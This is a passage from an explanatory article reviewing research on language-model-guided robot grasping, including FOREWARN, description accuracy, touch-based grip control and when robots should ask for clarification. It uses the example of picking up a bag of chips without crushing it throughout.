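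Access to the instruction wasn't enough either. The fourth method received both the instruction and the predicted outcomes, but Wu and colleagues had trained it to name the good plans without describing them first. Its success rate with the cup fell from 0.80 to 0.30. It had seen only one instruction per task during training, so it could learn to pick good plans without relating them to the instruction.

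The base policy also did better after the change, although it had no information about it, because more of its usual behaviour counted as right. If it behaved the same way in both sets of trials, about 20% of its cup runs, 40% of its bag runs and 60% of its fork runs were wrong under both instructions. Half of the fork demonstrations showed a high release, which could explain much of the fork figure, since Wu and colleagues consider a high drop undesirable in both cases. FOREWARN therefore had to avoid failures as well as pick the right part of the object.

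Wu and colleagues report 20 trials per method, but each figure in the table may rest on only ten, perhaps because the trials were split between the two instructions. For a success rate of 0.30, they give a margin of error of 0.14, which matches the standard error for ten trials. With 20 trials, it would be about 0.10. Some of the 30 rates would also probably be values such as 0.35 or 0.65, which are impossible with ten trials, but none are.

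If FOREWARN made no difference with the cup, a gap as large as the one between 0.30 and 0.80 would occur in about 0.4% of experiments with 20 trials per method and about 7% of experiments with ten. Over all three tasks under the changed instructions, the figures are about 0.2% and 4%. The improvement is probably real even with the smaller number of trials, but its size is uncertain.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

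The choice depends on the sentences, so if one wrongly describes a squeeze as an edge grip, the model can choose it and the robot will squeeze the bag. Wu and colleagues checked by hand whether the descriptions of test recordings were correct.

| What produced the description | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN, from predicted outcomes | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| FOREWARN, from the real recording | 0.92 | 0.77 |
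| GPT-4o, from predicted images | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, from real images | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned language model, from the planned movements alone | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Even with real images, GPT-4o described fewer than half of the bag runs correctly. In one example, it reported that the robot was holding the edge when the robot was holding the middle. GPT-4o had no training on these tasks, so the comparison with FOREWARN is uneven. But the model in the last row was fine-tuned on the same descriptions as FOREWARN and did no better than GPT-4o did with predicted images, so fine-tuning without a world model was not enough.

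GPT-4o is now an old model. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, used a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash to describe predicted images without fine-tuning it. They gave it example images and a rule for recognising each outcome. The full system worked well enough to place cups and insert blocks, but they assumed the descriptions were correct and did not report an accuracy figure for them. The descriptions also covered easier distinctions, such as whether the cup was in the left or the right bin. It is therefore still unclear how well newer models can distinguish an edge grip from a squeeze.

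An accuracy of 75% has different effects depending on how common the wanted grip is. Suppose three of the six candidate plans hold the bag by its edge and three squeeze it, and the model describes each one correctly 75% of the time. If it picks at random among the plans it has described as edge grips, the robot will really use the edge in about 78% of attempts. If only one of the six plans uses the edge, this falls to about 42%, because the five squeezes offer more chances for a misleading description. (If no description mentions the edge, the calculation assumes a random choice among all six.)

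Wu and colleagues also used FOREWARN as an alarm that checks a single plan before the arm carries it out. In 20 test runs with the bag under the first instruction, it caught 77% of the bad plans and accepted 71% of the good ones. When they examined the parts of the system separately, the reasoning was usually sound, and they attribute most failures to imprecise predictions by the world model.

### Speed and grip force

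Each decision took 3.7 seconds on average. Predicting the outcomes took 0.1 seconds, describing them 1.3 and choosing between them 2.3. The fork task has separate decisions for picking up and placing, so the two together would take over seven seconds. The robot carries out each chosen plan without checking again, so the language model can't change the plan if the bag starts to slip halfway through.

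A smaller checker could run more often. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a compact checker with large vision-language models, for a policy that proposes new movements every eight steps. Because the compact checker learns from how 100 rollouts per task ended, it could have the same weakness as a success reward in the chips example.

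Choosing where to hold the bag doesn't settle how hard to hold it. Wu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, added a second stage for this. The robot first uses predicted images to choose a plan. It then adjusts the next few movements according to the predicted signals from a touch sensor on its fingertip, while staying close to the chosen plan. The score for touch is

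touch reward = cos(predicted touch signal, description of the wanted contact)

Networks turn both the signal and the description into lists of numbers, and are trained to give similar lists to a touch and the words for it. The cosine is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. An instruction such as "grasp lightly" can therefore affect the force without anyone writing a limit in newtons.

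In three real tasks, this improved overall success by 51% over the base policy and by at least 33% over methods that used only vision or only touch. One task was moving liquid with a pipette, which required the robot to squeeze the bulb at the right moment. The method also seems suited to gripping a bag of chips lightly, though the experiments did not test this. The first stage relies on Robometer, the general reward model that had trouble telling one drawer from another, so it could still choose the wrong plan before touch is used.

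### How much does the robot infer by itself?

The original preferences were implicit, but the instructions in these tests revealed much of them. For the bag, the instruction was to "minimize the contact region to avoid crushing contents inside", which includes both the harm and a way to prevent it. The changed instruction for the fork likewise specified the largest contact region, so the model only had to identify that part of the fork.

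The cup task comes closest to a test of inference. The first instruction was to "serve the cup of water to the guest", with no mention of the gripper or contamination. The second mentioned oil on the handle but didn't say to hold the rim. FOREWARN succeeded in 80% of trials with each instruction. The model apparently accounted for guests not wanting a gripper in their water and for oily handles being slippery. The first fork instruction is an intermediate case because it mentions sanitation, which suggests holding the handle, but not the soft release that the earlier user wanted.

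Some of the preference also came from the descriptions. The researchers described which part of the object the gripper touched because they knew that this mattered. If they had written only that the robot picked up the bag, the model could not have chosen a gentle grip, however much it had learned about chips. It would be useful to test which grip the robot chooses when told only to "pick up the bag of chips", but the researchers did not do this.

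Using words does have one clear advantage for the chips. A language model can use what it learned from text to connect "squeezes the middle of the bag" with broken chips that no camera would show, even if no user has ranked a crushed bag.

In *LangGrasp*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) also use a fine-tuned language model to work out what an instruction leaves unsaid and identify the object and the part to grasp. *Adaptive Vision-Language Grasping via Composable Foundation Priors and Generalizable Grasp Synthesis* (2026) adds that the surroundings matter as well as the task, for example when clutter blocks the way to part of a mug. A robot might then correctly identify the handle as the part to hold but be unable to reach it.

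Common sense helps a robot infer what a person wants only when the preference is a common one. In *Interpretable Human-in-the-Loop In-Context Preference Learning Via Preference Boundaries*, Chen, Shah and Bobu tested whether GPT-4o, standing in for the robot, could infer a person's unstated preference from their corrections. They ran five trials per task. When the person wanted books arranged by colour and corrected the position of one book, the unaided model's accuracy was only 0.20, and it often kept sorting by author or title. When the person wanted decorated clothes washed as delicates, its accuracy was 0.56 after four corrections.

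Chen and colleagues then had the model propose five possible preferences after each correction, and a person marked the closest one. Accuracy rose to 0.75 in both tasks. Sorting by colour was fourth on the model's list on average, so the model could generate the preference but didn't rate it as likely. The same could be true of a user's wish for the fork to be released quietly. A language model may have learned that some people dislike the noise but have no evidence that this user does.

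A robot can struggle to follow even a stated preference when no separate model chooses its plans. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 312 simulated tasks that measure task success and preference satisfaction separately. The policies receive the preference in words, such as an instruction to avoid part of the table or to turn a mug's handle outwards. In some tasks, they receive only a fact about the user, such as a liking for protecting table surfaces, and must infer that the mug should go on a coaster.

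Current vision-language-action models struggled to follow these preferences without further training. They could learn a preference from demonstrations, but still had difficulty applying it to new tasks and handling conflicts between preferences. The changed instruction for the bag contains such a conflict. A person who asks for stability probably still doesn't want crumbs, yet Wu and colleagues counted a squeeze as the right behaviour.

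### When should the robot ask?

If an instruction leaves room for doubt, the robot can ask the user before it moves. The method by Yuan and colleagues builds on FOREWARN and adds an option to the list of plans: "none of the above". The language model then estimates a probability for each option in two stages. It lists what the user might mean, and judges how well each option fits each meaning:

P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

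where the sum runs over the possible meanings. One of their examples is a request to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If every plan uses the right-hand hole, a model that simply compares the plans will tend to accept one of them. A model that first considers that the user may be left-handed will give some probability to "none of the above".

Language models are often too sure of themselves, so Yuan and colleagues don't take these probabilities at face value. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers. They collected 80 such examples, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones. Each covers a whole task with several decisions, and its score is

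score = 1 − the lowest probability given to any correct option

The method is meant to give the robot a list of plausible options that includes all the correct ones at least 85% of the time. For 80 examples, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 69th (0.85 × 81, rounded up). If that score were 0.65, every option with a probability of at least 0.35 would go on the list. The robot then acts if the list contains a single plan, asks a question if it contains several options, and asks a person to take over if it contains only "none of the above".

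The next table applies this threshold to the chips, with invented probabilities.

| Instruction | Edge grip | Squeeze | None of the above | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the chips whole" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | Holds the edge |
| "Get the chips for the casserole" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | Asks whether to crush them |
| "Keep the chips whole", but every plan squeezes | – | 0.05 | 0.95 | Asks a person to take over |

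Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty". They ran 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones, such as "just put the cup away". The base policy succeeded in 35% of the trials in each set. The table shows how often the other systems succeeded and how often they chose a wrong plan. In the remaining trials, the robot asked for help, sometimes unnecessarily.

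| System | Clear: success | Clear: wrong choice | Ambiguous: success | Ambiguous: wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | 80% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| With questions | 85% | 5% | 65% | 10% |
| With questions and further learning | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |

Asking questions reduced wrong choices from eight trials to two when the instruction was ambiguous, but made little difference when it was clear. Prompting the language model to reason step by step before giving its probabilities worked less well, because it then treated almost everything as ambiguous and asked a question nearly every time, which would soon annoy users.

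The 85% guarantee applies only to situations like those in the calibration examples, and it assumes that the world model and the descriptions are right. If the model mistakes a squeeze for an edge grip, its confidence may be so high that the robot never asks for clarification. The list also includes only meanings the model generates, so it could omit a preference for a soft release.

The threshold also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. With a threshold of 0.35, the robot would start squeezing despite a 20% chance that the user wants whole chips. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes an alternative for a robot that is unsure which object a person means. The robot weighs the downside of asking a question against the expected benefit of an answer. If wrongly crushing the chips is ten times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, and the answer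 would settle what the user wants, the robot should ask whenever the risk of wrongly crushing them exceeds 10%.

The experiments by Yuan and colleagues concern where to put an object, not how to hold it. Questions about a grasp may be harder to answer. If the robot asks "edge or middle?", the user might not realise that one of them breaks the chips, so the robot would also need to mention the consequence.

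### What if every plan is bad?

No choice among plans can help if all of them squeeze the bag. When a share p of the policy's plans uses the edge, the chance that at least one of n plans does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 40%, ten plans almost always include an edge grip. But in the earlier example, strong training on task success reduced the edge grip to about 3% of plans. At that rate, the chance of finding one is 95% among 100 plans but only 26% among ten. Even if 100 plans include a few edge grips, FOREWARN might lose them when it averages each group. Training a policy for success and relying on a run-time check to avoid side effects could therefore leave no good plan to select.

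This problem came up even in the simple cup task. Yuan and colleagues drew ten plans at a time from a policy trained on both bins. In 5 of the 20 test scenarios with clear instructions, none of the plans placed the cup as the user had asked. FOREWARN has no reliable way to detect when this happens, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation.

When the robot asks a person to take over, it also records the correction. A small network learns the difference between the person's movements and those the base policy would have made, and a second network learns when to apply that difference. The robot then samples half its plans with the correction and half without it, so it keeps the grasps it already had. For the chips, a person could demonstrate an edge grip, and the robot could still squeeze them for a cook who wants crumbs.

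People had to control the arm for about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The copies' movements can differ even when all of them would work, which leads to unnecessary calls.

The further learning had a drawback that the success rates don't show. In the ambiguous trials, the robot correctly asked for physical help five times out of 20 before the training and never afterwards. Successes rose from 13 to 16, but wrong choices also rose from two to four, though these numbers are too small to show a trend. More successes would be worth the extra mistakes if a mistake only meant a cup in the wrong bin, since anyone can move the cup. But a wrong choice with a bag of chips could do permanent damage, and a user might prefer the robot that asked for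 help more often.
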